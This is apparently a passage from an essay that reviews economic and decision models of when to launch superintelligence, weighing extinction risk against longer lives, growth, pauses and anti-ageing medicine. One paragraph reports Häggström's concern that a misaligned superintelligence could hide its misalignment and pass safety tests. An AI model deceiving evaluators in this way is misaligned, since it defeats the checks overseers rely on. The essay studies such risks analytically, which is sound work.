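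When AGI is available at the start and later progress is 5% a year, this policy delays the launch by an average of 1.4 years if the system's true starting risk is 1%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Without tests, people would have to choose the same pause whatever the starting risk, and the best would be 3.9 years. On average, testing delays the launch by a little over a year and cuts the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%.

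Tests don't always make the launch safer. With later progress of 10% a year, they bring the launch forward by about two years on average and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still benefit by the model's measure, because good results spare them a long, unnecessary wait. The overall gains are small in every scenario, at most 3.6%, though Bostrom attributes this to his assumption of few and rather weak tests.

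He also points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, so a dangerous system might also pass the tests. If it did, researchers would be fixing only the faults it did not hide, and the burst of progress in Phase 2 could be partly an illusion. The case for hurrying towards AGI depends heavily on that burst, because reaching Phase 2 early would have no special advantage if safety improved no faster afterwards than before.

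### High risk at launch

Häggström complains that in some cases the paper's model favours launching immediately at a 95% risk of catastrophe. This is true of the simplest timing model when safety makes no progress, because a 5% chance of living another 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 expected without AI. But the result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3%, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

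Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. The reader who rebuilt the model tried a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% of its current level each year. He found that the best time to launch was when the risk was still 32%, though he thought people should wait a few decades for it to fall close to zero. In the model, waiting 50 years would bring the risk below 4%, but 71% of the people alive today would be dead by then, and average life expectancy would be about 414 years, compared with 774 if they launched at 32%. With more realistic death rates, the best launch would come later, at a risk somewhere under 20%.

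That is still an enormous risk, and changing the assumed death rate will not remove it. If all deaths count equally, whatever their cause, it makes no sense to wait for a risk of 1% while several per cent of us die in the meantime. Someone who finds a launch at 20% risk intolerable has to reject the assumption that all deaths count equally, or count something besides the lifespans of living people.

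### The assumed rate of progress

All of these results depend on r, the annual rate at which safety improves. Nobody knows this rate, so, like the current risk, it is a matter of judgement. At a starting risk of 80%, people should launch immediately if safety improves by 0.1% a year. If it improves by 10% a year, they should wait nearly 14 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 19%.

The risk might not fall steadily either. If AI systems gain capabilities faster than researchers learn to control them, a launch next year could be more dangerous than one today. A pause might give safety work time to catch up, or it might deprive researchers of the systems they need to study. Bostrom is right to advise readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, but it is hard to draw much else from his table because its entries range from "Launch asap" to "Never".

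The numbers are less useful than the general lesson that waiting makes sense as long as each further year is expected to save more lives by reducing the risk of catastrophe than it loses by delaying AI's benefits. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore have some idea of what researchers would achieve during it, and so should anyone who opposes a delay because they think researchers would achieve nothing.

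### Would people ever launch?

One reader suspected that people who followed this rule would never launch. Suppose they run the model today and find that they should wait three years. A year later, the dead no longer count and the survivors again have an average of 40 years left, so the model again gives a three-year wait, and this repeats every year.

The risk of catastrophe falls during the wait, so people don't keep postponing the launch forever. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After one year, the risk is 45% and the best remaining wait is 8.4 years. The threshold for launching stays at a risk of 18.6%, so people get closer to it each year. If progress stopped, the threshold would jump to 97%, and they should launch at once unless the risk were higher than that.

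Real people might still put off the launch forever. In a footnote, Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a moment. This is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to care far more about something unpleasant now than about the same thing slightly later. The people in charge could also keep postponing a launch if they were always fairly young and healthy. They would have good reason to wait for decades, and by the time they were old, younger people with the same reason would have replaced them.

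Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over the launch date. A medical breakthrough that cut mortality before the launch would also lower the threshold, but it would be a good reason for the delay.

### Could a pause backfire?

Nobody can simply choose the launch date that is best in a model. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or just a campaign for one, could make matters worse. Governments might pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it would help. They might burden safety researchers with paperwork. Work could move underground or to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security would shift it towards the military. If states agreed on a ban, some might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and enforcing it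 might require a dangerously powerful control apparatus. If nobody listened to the warnings and no disaster followed, the people who gave them would lose credibility.

Chips and algorithms might also keep improving while large AI projects were paused, so that AI advanced abruptly when the pause ended. This was a central worry in an earlier essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, which attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in ability. It argues that a pause would probably be bad for humanity overall, even if it helped alignment research.

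A short pause could also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares such a pause to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit, which governments may never lift. People alive today would then lose the whole benefit rather than get it a few years late.

A commenter on Bostrom's post called most of the listed dangers of a pause strawmen. He argued that if developers go underground or states cheat, the pause has failed, which doesn't show that a successful one would be harmful. He said a proper pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, so there would be no leap when it ended. He pointed out that governments control nuclear material without having created a global totalitarian state, and thought large data centres were no harder to control. He also said the industry was already uniting against its critics.

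He is right that these are mostly descriptions of a failed pause. But people who campaign for a pause can't guarantee that it will succeed, so they need to consider how likely it is to fail and how bad that would be. Bostrom's list doesn't help them much, because it gives no probabilities and doesn't compare a failed pause with an unrestrained race, which could also end in secrecy and military control. He concedes that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by winning more money for safety research.

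The commenter has a weaker reply to the concern that a pause could become permanent. He says a realistic global pause would end when there was a global consensus that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. But agreement on either could take a very long time, so a temporary pause might become indefinite.

Bostrom's preferred kind of pause avoids most of these problems. Once the leading developer has AGI, it would use up its lead over its rivals on extra safety work. This needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but it would be short. In his February 2026 paper, Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a small number of months. That might cover the 3.6 months he recommends at a starting risk of 5%, but not the 16 months he recommends at 20%.

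A longer pause would require rivals to stop too. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle. Such a deal would be difficult to negotiate in the few months between building AGI and launching it, so the two countries would probably have to start negotiating well before anyone had built it.

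## Economic models that weigh growth and longer lives against extinction

Bostrom values superintelligence mainly for the years of life it would add. It might also make people much richer, and economists have tried to work out how much risk that would justify. Most start from a model by Charles Jones of Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that might kill everyone but would raise economic growth to 10% a year, compared with an average of about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. An economics journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

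Jones found that higher incomes, even infinite ones, justify only a small risk of extinction for people with ordinary attitudes to money, but that longer lives justify a much larger risk.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simplest model, people choose how many years, T, to run the AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a chance δ (delta) each year that it kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The survivors then keep their new standard of living for good. The best T is the one that maximises

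e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u(c) is the value of a year lived at consumption c, and death counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the life people can expect to lose, and the right side is the consumption they gain. Jones uses the value of a statistical life to estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person was about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6.

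If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should run it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the limit falls to 5 years of consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should never switch the AI on.

In the 1% case, everything depends on how quickly v(c) climbs from 6 to 10 as people get richer. Jones uses the standard utility function for consumption,

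u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

which becomes ū + log c when γ is 1. This γ is risk aversion over consumption, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Jones sets ū so that v(c) is 6 today.

With γ = 1, or logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same utility. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but exposes them to a 33% risk of extinction over that period. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With γ = 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, when they have taken a 2% risk.

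Poorer people should accept more risk because extra money benefits them more. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. They should accept even the 2% annual risk until their consumption reaches about 86% of today's American average. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his research institute, SIEPR, Jones suggests that poorer countries may be more willing than rich ones to accept the risk. He also warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

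### Why infinite wealth adds so little

Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. The AI carries a single risk of killing everyone on the day people adopt it, and its benefits then arrive over time. Without it, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. If today's consumption counts as 1, the value of the future to each person is

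U(g, m) = ū / (r + m) − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + m + (γ − 1)g)]

where m is the mortality hazard and r is a discount rate, which Jones sets at 1%. The acceptable risk is 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI), the same formula as for the heart patient.

Strictly, r is the discount rate minus the birth rate, because Jones's planner also counts people who are not yet born. But if we set births to zero and discount at 1%, the formula covers only people alive today and gives exactly the same results. These are the highest risks the planner would accept:

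| Risk aversion over consumption (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The second column represents an economic singularity, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. At γ = 2, this raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. When γ is above 1, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks so fast that the value of a year of life can never exceed ū. At γ = 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth makes each year only a sixth better. At γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5, so the improvement is only a twelfth. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of that improvement anyway.

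When γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that a large economic literature focuses on higher values of γ. The result's lack of appeal is a fair reason to distrust a model of infinite wealth, but it isn't evidence about how much people value money.

In a footnote to his 2024 forum post on *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought a modern medicine or a computer. If superintelligence invented things that doubled ū, Jones's formula with γ = 2 and infinite consumption would give an acceptable risk of 54%, even if no one lived longer. Such a doubling is close to Bostrom's assumption that life after a launch could be twice as good. Jones's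 low figures for wealth therefore apply to an AI that gives people far more of what money can already buy.

### Why longer life justifies more

When AI also halves mortality, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29.0% at γ = 2 and 26.5% at γ = 3. Almost all of this comes from the extra years. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, Jones's formula would give 28% at γ = 1.01, 26% at γ = 2 and 25% at γ = 3. Attitudes to money hardly matter here, though they made a large difference when AI only raised growth.

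Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person who risks years of life to gain more of them doesn't have to convert one good into another. His model also has no risk aversion over life-years, so apart from discounting, the 150th year counts as much as the 50th.

Houlden shows how to reproduce the 25% figure. With 1% discounting, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, and one of 200 years is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Without discounting, it would be 1 − 100/200, or 50%.

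This also explains most of the gap between Jones's 25% and Bostrom's 97%. Bostrom's first model raises remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years and doesn't discount future years. Discounting them at 1% lowers the 97% to 69%. Jones starts from a life expectancy of 100 years, which lowers the acceptable risk further. At a 1% discount rate, an endless life is worth no more than 100 undiscounted years, twice the discounted value of the lives people in his model already have, so even immortality would justify a risk only slightly above 50%.

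A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, can reduce or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also extends lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years, a lower rate reduces the acceptable risk, eventually to zero, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves mortality, a rate close to the lowest the model allows raises the acceptable risk to about 91%, even at γ = 3. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Without this assumption, he finds a milder effect. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they all live, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being should accept a 50% risk.

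This result can be reconciled with *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom concluded that anyone who cares about future generations should put safety first. Jones's planner has to adopt the AI now or never, whereas someone who cares about the next billion years could wait until AI is safer, and future generations would still get their longer lives. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

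### Is extinction worse than the deaths it causes?

Like Bostrom, Jones assumes that a death from cancer and a death from AI are equally bad, so a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people instinctively see the two as different, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

We can work out by how much. Suppose extinction is k times as bad as the loss of everyone's ordinary remaining life. The formula for acceptable risk becomes

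acceptable risk = (V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ + (k − 1) × V₀)

When k is 1, this is the usual formula. For Jones's planner with γ = 3 and halved mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 26.5% to 15% if extinction is twice as bad, and to 3.5% if it is ten times as bad. Bostrom's 97% falls only to 77% if extinction is ten times as bad. So a strong aversion to extinction restores most of Jones's original caution if AI would add decades of life, but not if it would add many centuries.

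The parameter k measures how much worse extinction is than the same number of separate deaths. On the impersonal view, it could be enormous. On the person-affecting view, the extra loss has to fall on people alive today, perhaps because they care about what happens after they die. Some effects reduce k. For example, extinction leaves no survivors to grieve, so it avoids a loss that separate deaths cause.

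Evolution may explain the instinct. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner cite work by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who concluded that evolution should make us more averse to shared risks than to equal risks that people run separately. If each member of a large family independently faces a 10% chance of death, the family will probably survive, but if they all live or die together, there is a 10% chance that the whole family dies. An evolutionary explanation doesn't settle whether someone who cares only about the people now alive ought to give shared risks more weight.

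### A limit of one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion than Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They assume that an AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion over consumption of 2, values they call realistic, a planner should build it only if the risk of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45%.

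Jones's planner with the same risk aversion would accept a risk of about 5%, thousands of times as much as Growiec and Prettner's. Most of that gap comes from how much each model assumes a year of life is worth. Jones sets that value with a separate constant, ū. Growiec and Prettner's utility function has no such constant and measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Someone who spends $47,000 a year would then value a year of life at over $2 billion.

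Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but value a year of life at 6 years of consumption, as Jones does, the acceptable risk is about 8%. Their logarithmic case is more believable, because with the same starting consumption, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption.

They also consider an AI that seems friendly at first and kills everyone later. At γ = 2, their planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth only if the extinction came at least 379 years after the AI took over. With logarithmic utility, 42 years would be enough. The planner acts for humanity as a whole and ignores individual deaths. Extinction in 379 years would not affect most people alive today unless the AI had also greatly extended their lives.

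Their main calculations leave out longer lives. They mention that AI might reduce other dangers, and describe this as equivalent to Jones's case of lower mortality. But they compare the risk from AI with the chance that an asteroid, a pandemic or a war wipes out humanity, and find the risk from AI several orders of magnitude greater. Jones's planner weighs the risk from AI against an individual's chance of dying from any cause, which is about 1% a year. Their argument therefore does not refute his result about longer lives.

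Both models treat a misaligned superintelligence as fatal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes research like Jones's for assuming such harm. As in Bostrom's model, if people might survive a misaligned AI, they can tolerate a higher chance of misalignment but not a higher risk of death.

### Growth without AI and the value of a pause

In Jones's simplest model, the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off. Houlden lets it grow at 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15, and the total risk people should take drops from 31% to about 14%. In another of his cases, a planner who would have used the AI for a while should never switch it on.

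Houlden also looked at a six-month pause before an AI that would bring 30% growth. He assumed that safety work during the pause would lower the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, because it delayed the benefits. It helped only when the planner had low risk aversion over consumption and either discounted the future lightly or got the larger cut in risk. A planner with low risk aversion wants to run the AI for decades, so they benefit from the lower annual risk for much longer. The pause raised the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowered it by around 0.4% in the cases where it did harm.

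He then let the planner choose how long to pause, with the annual risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At first, he reported that the planner would pause only if safety progress was fast and either risk aversion or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he added a correction saying that his code had sometimes stopped at a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With new code, pausing was worthwhile in cases where the original table had no pause. He did not update that table, so it is not reliable evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

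Houlden had to make an assumption about how quickly safety work reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. In Gan's model, an AI laboratory divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger systems. It can devote all of its computing power to safety for the first few months, then follow its original development schedule a few months late. Computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much at each stage. It can then follow the same schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

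The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control, which people might survive. Gan takes its 75% probability at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research is only just productive enough to fulfill the plan's promises, the probability drops to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan doesn't judge whether 8% is acceptable. If loss of control killed everyone, an 8% risk would be too high for Jones's planner with γ = 2 if AI brought only faster growth, but well below the limit if AI also halved mortality.

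### Paying to reduce the risk

Someone who would accept a 25% risk of death for a longer life would still pay a lot to reduce that risk. Even Growiec and Prettner's planner with logarithmic utility, who would tolerate a 45% risk, would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At their assumed growth rate of 30%, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years despite this sacrifice.

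Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for twenty years, if the spending removed the whole risk. This argument gives no weight to future generations.

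Jones then builds a model in which spending can remove only part of the risk. In his baseline case, the risk is 1%, at most half of it can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He calculates that Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with other assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

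In the baseline result, ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP would cost about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The error appears to come from mismatched units, because the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life at 180 times one year's consumption. This makes the benefits look ten times too large relative to the costs. The simulations use the same set-up.

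With matching units, the optimum in the baseline case is to spend nothing on reducing the risk, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the optimum in the corrected model is still to spend about 8% of GDP a year for a decade. The case for very large spending therefore depends on whether the risk is several per cent, as many researchers believe, and whether money can reduce it.

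The Covid comparison avoids this problem but gives a lower figure. Giving up 4% of one year's GDP in response to a 0.3% risk is equivalent to giving up about 13% of a year's GDP for a 1% risk, or 1.3% a year over a decade. Jones warns against relying on the analogy, since there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The analogy also doesn't show how much the same spending would reduce the risk from AI.

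People might have less reason to pay to prevent one extinction risk if they expect another disaster to kill them anyway. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models individual death and human extinction separately, and finds that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. Both dangers make people less likely to live to see the future, so they discount it more heavily and have less to gain by protecting it.

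All these calculations are for a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses, but AI companies are in a different position. Jones notes that their decisions have huge effects on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if one of them reaches AGI. Beyond a critical market size, the companies keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

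## The case for waiting while medicine extends lives by other means

In the models discussed so far, only superintelligence extends lives. In Bostrom's model, people have 40 more years to live without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. In Jones's, mortality halves only if people adopt the AI. But life expectancy rose for more than a century without AI. If ordinary research, perhaps with help from AI much weaker than superintelligence, could defeat ageing within a few decades, most people alive today could have long lives without taking the risk of a launch.

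Someone who cares only about people alive today can accept this argument for delay.

### What a cure for ageing would change

Suppose medicine were certain to defeat ageing in 30 years and give everyone still alive the same 1,400 years that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. About 62 million people die each year, and that number will rise as today's population ages, so roughly a quarter of people alive today would die before the cure arrived. Average life expectancy without superintelligence would be about 1,080 years instead of 40, and the highest risk worth taking to launch superintelligence now rather than never would fall from 97% to about 23%. That is close to the share of people who would die during the 30 years, because they are the only ones an immediate launch could save.

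Nobody can be certain of a cure, though. If a cure has a 50% chance of arriving in 30 years, and people otherwise have their usual 40 years left, the acceptable risk of catastrophe is 60%. If the chance is 10%, the acceptable risk rises to 90%. So someone fairly optimistic about medicine could still prefer a very dangerous AI launch to none at all.

The case for waiting is stronger when people can launch later. In the earlier example, where safety work cuts the risk by 10% of its level each year, they should launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. If medicine reduced the mortality hazard from the model's 2.5% a year to 0.25%, they should wait until the risk falls to 1.7%. Starting from a risk of 20%, they would wait almost 24 years instead of eight months, because far fewer people would die during each year of waiting.

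### Bostrom's 50-year example

Bostrom accepts this reasoning and adds that an expected breakthrough can justify delay even before it arrives. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. We would spend five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at a tenth of it, which adds up to the risk of waiting 9.5 years now. At today's actual death rate, about 7% of people would die during the wait. If safety work cut a 50% risk of catastrophe by 5% of its remaining level each year, the risk after 50 years would be under 4%, so the wait would be well worth it.

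His calculation assumes that death rates fall by 90%, which is more than a 90% slowdown in ageing would achieve. If ageing slowed tenfold, people would keep roughly their present chance of dying each year for decades. That chance is tiny for a 20-year-old but far higher for an 80-year-old, who would be unlikely to survive another 50 years. For old people to lose little by waiting that long, medicine would have to reverse ageing as well as slow it.

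### Falling and rising mortality

Bostrom also calculates how a change in mortality would affect the pause between building AGI and launching it. In the optimistic version, mortality drops to the post-launch level, 1 in 1,400 a year, as soon as AGI is available. In the pessimistic version, it doubles to 1 in 20. These are the best pauses if AGI is available today and safety progress, after the early burst, slows to 5% a year:

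| Risk when AGI arrives | Mortality unchanged, 3% discounting | Mortality falls, 3% discounting | Mortality falls, 1.5% discounting | Mortality doubles, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
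| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years | 5.0 years |

With a 3% discount rate and a 20% risk of catastrophe, almost abolishing death doesn't lengthen the pause at all. Bostrom says this is because most of the safety progress comes early in the pause and because the discount rate matters far more than a mortality hazard of 0.07%.

It may seem odd that anyone would launch a dangerous superintelligence when medicine had already given them 1,400 years. They do so in these calculations because Bostrom also assumes that life after a launch will be twice as good, and discounting makes people impatient for it. The simpler timing model, without risk aversion, makes this easy to see. If mortality is already as low before the launch as after it, the launch threshold becomes

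p* = (1 − q₀/q₁) × (m₁ + ρ) / (m₁ + ρ + r)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after the launch, m₁ is the mortality hazard, ρ is the discount rate and r is the rate of safety progress. If life becomes twice as good and safety improves by 10% a year, the threshold is 11.3% with 3% discounting, 6.5% with 1.5%, and only 0.3% with none. Someone who didn't discount at all would wait about 47 years for a 50% risk to fall to that level. If life after the launch were no better than before, q₀/q₁ would be 1 and the threshold would be zero, so anyone who wanted superintelligence only to escape death would have no reason to accept any risk from it once medicine had made that escape possible.

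The modest changes at 3% discounting are weak evidence that medical progress matters little, because they depend on how much better life would become and how much people mind waiting for that improvement.

These calculations also assume that mortality changes only when AGI arrives, and that people can't choose when it arrives. Bostrom advises hurrying to build AGI ("swift to harbor"), but he doesn't work out whether people who expect a cure for ageing without AGI should still hurry. They would have less reason to, since much of the case for hurrying is that people would otherwise die of old age before AGI arrives.

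Bostrom thinks that if mortality changes sharply around the arrival of AGI, it is more likely to rise than fall. New medicines need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world, whereas AI short of superintelligence could quickly help people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, or it could raise tensions enough to start a major war. This gives him a reason to keep the pause short. But his pessimistic case is extreme, with about 400 million deaths in the first year, more than six times the current annual number.

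### The missing probability

The LessWrong user DaystarEld complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that biotechnology will let people now in their thirties and forties live long enough to escape ageing. Bostrom models eight schedules of safety progress and three discount rates in detail, but treats biotechnology, which DaystarEld considered the most reasonable alternative way of saving people's lives, as a sensitivity check. DaystarEld argued that leaving this chance out of the main tables amounts to assuming it is close to zero, and makes the paper seem to represent the interests of someone over 60 with cancer and no family rather than those of everyone alive today.

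A defender of the paper pointed to its calculations that assume falling mortality. DaystarEld answered that these show what a breakthrough would change, but not how likely one is. DaystarEld was right, and Bostrom more or less conceded the point. He added some remarks on medicine in the comments but apologised that they included no numbers.

In those remarks, Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait optimal. He said that technical progress had been slow so far, and that expensive treatments would be unlikely to make much difference worldwide. He had some hope that AI could speed up the research before becoming superintelligent, and he saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

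Another reader doubted that most people want radically longer lives. He wrote that societies would give the goal some priority if they did, but that people mostly regard it as a neurotic wish of the very rich. If he is right, medicine could be slow to defeat ageing because few people are trying.

### Treatments against ageing

Some very rich people are funding research into ageing. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, started the company's ageing research arm, Calico Labs, in 2013. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), Altos Labs began in 2022 with three billion dollars and is probably the largest bioscience start-up ever. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, invested in another anti-ageing company, Retro Biosciences, so he has a stake in both AI and anti-ageing research as ways to extend life.

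Much of the recent excitement is about cellular reprogramming, which tries to return old cells to a younger state. Shinya Yamanaka won a share of the 2012 Nobel Prize for using four genes to turn adult cells into something like embryonic ones. A patient's nerve cells need to remain nerve cells, so researchers now try to rejuvenate cells without returning them to an embryonic state. Life Biosciences is trying this with ER-100, a treatment that carries the instructions for three proteins that switch genes on and off.

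In April 2026 an ophthalmologist in California injected ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The patient was the first participant in a trial of reprogramming, according to Ledford (2026), in *World-first*. By October, three people had received the treatment, which appeared to be safe, and two of them had early signs of better vision, according to Park's (2026) report from a conference of eye doctors, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*.

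Three patients are too few to establish that ER-100 works, and better eyesight wouldn't add much to anyone's lifespan. The developers chose the eye partly because it is enclosed and has special defences against inflammation, which makes it a safer place to start. To reduce deaths, reprogramming would have to work in the heart, blood vessels and brain, where a cell that lost its normal function or began to divide uncontrollably could kill the patient. This phase of the trial will include just 12 people, could last five years, and needs to show only that the treatment is safe, so even if everything goes well, a treatment for the whole body is a long way off.

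Demographers doubt that progress will be rapid. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless we can markedly slow ageing itself.

Curing individual diseases won't be enough, because someone who survives cancer at 85 still has an 85-year-old heart. *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life extension* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes a 2002 article in which Olshansky and two co-authors wrote that slowing ageing would improve health and lengthen life far more than eliminating heart disease, cancer, stroke and other diseases of old age. The three were also critics of the anti-ageing industry, and gave an annual "Silver Fleece Award" to draw attention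 to its quackery.

People who hope to wait for medicine need a treatment that substantially slows human ageing. Past gains in life expectancy give little reason to expect one, but they can't rule it out, since nobody has yet had such a treatment. A 3% chance of getting one in the next 30 years would be hard to refute, and so would a 30% chance. At 3%, the acceptable risk of catastrophe from launching AI now rather than never would still be 95%, and at 30% it would be 75%.

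### How fast could AI extend lives?

AI could make these estimates out of date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical research into five to ten. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites this alongside similar predictions by other heads of AI companies, but describes its own researchers as "cautiously ambivalent".

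If Amodei is right, a 40-year-old might need to wait only a decade or two for very effective medicine. But his forecast is only limited help to people who want to delay superintelligence. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he bases it on a huge number of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Fully using such a system could amount to launching the superintelligence they hoped to delay.

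Weaker AI has already produced some promising treatments. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a 12-week trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, in 71 patients. The company had used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some, though the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug prolongs life. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a system called Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, that identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin and a similar system from Google DeepMind did in hours the reading, hypothesis generation and data analysis that would normally take a research team weeks or months.

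Finding a candidate drug is only the first step, and AI has so far done less to speed up the rest. Researchers still have to test the drug in people, which takes a long time when the benefit is a slower decline over many years. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science.

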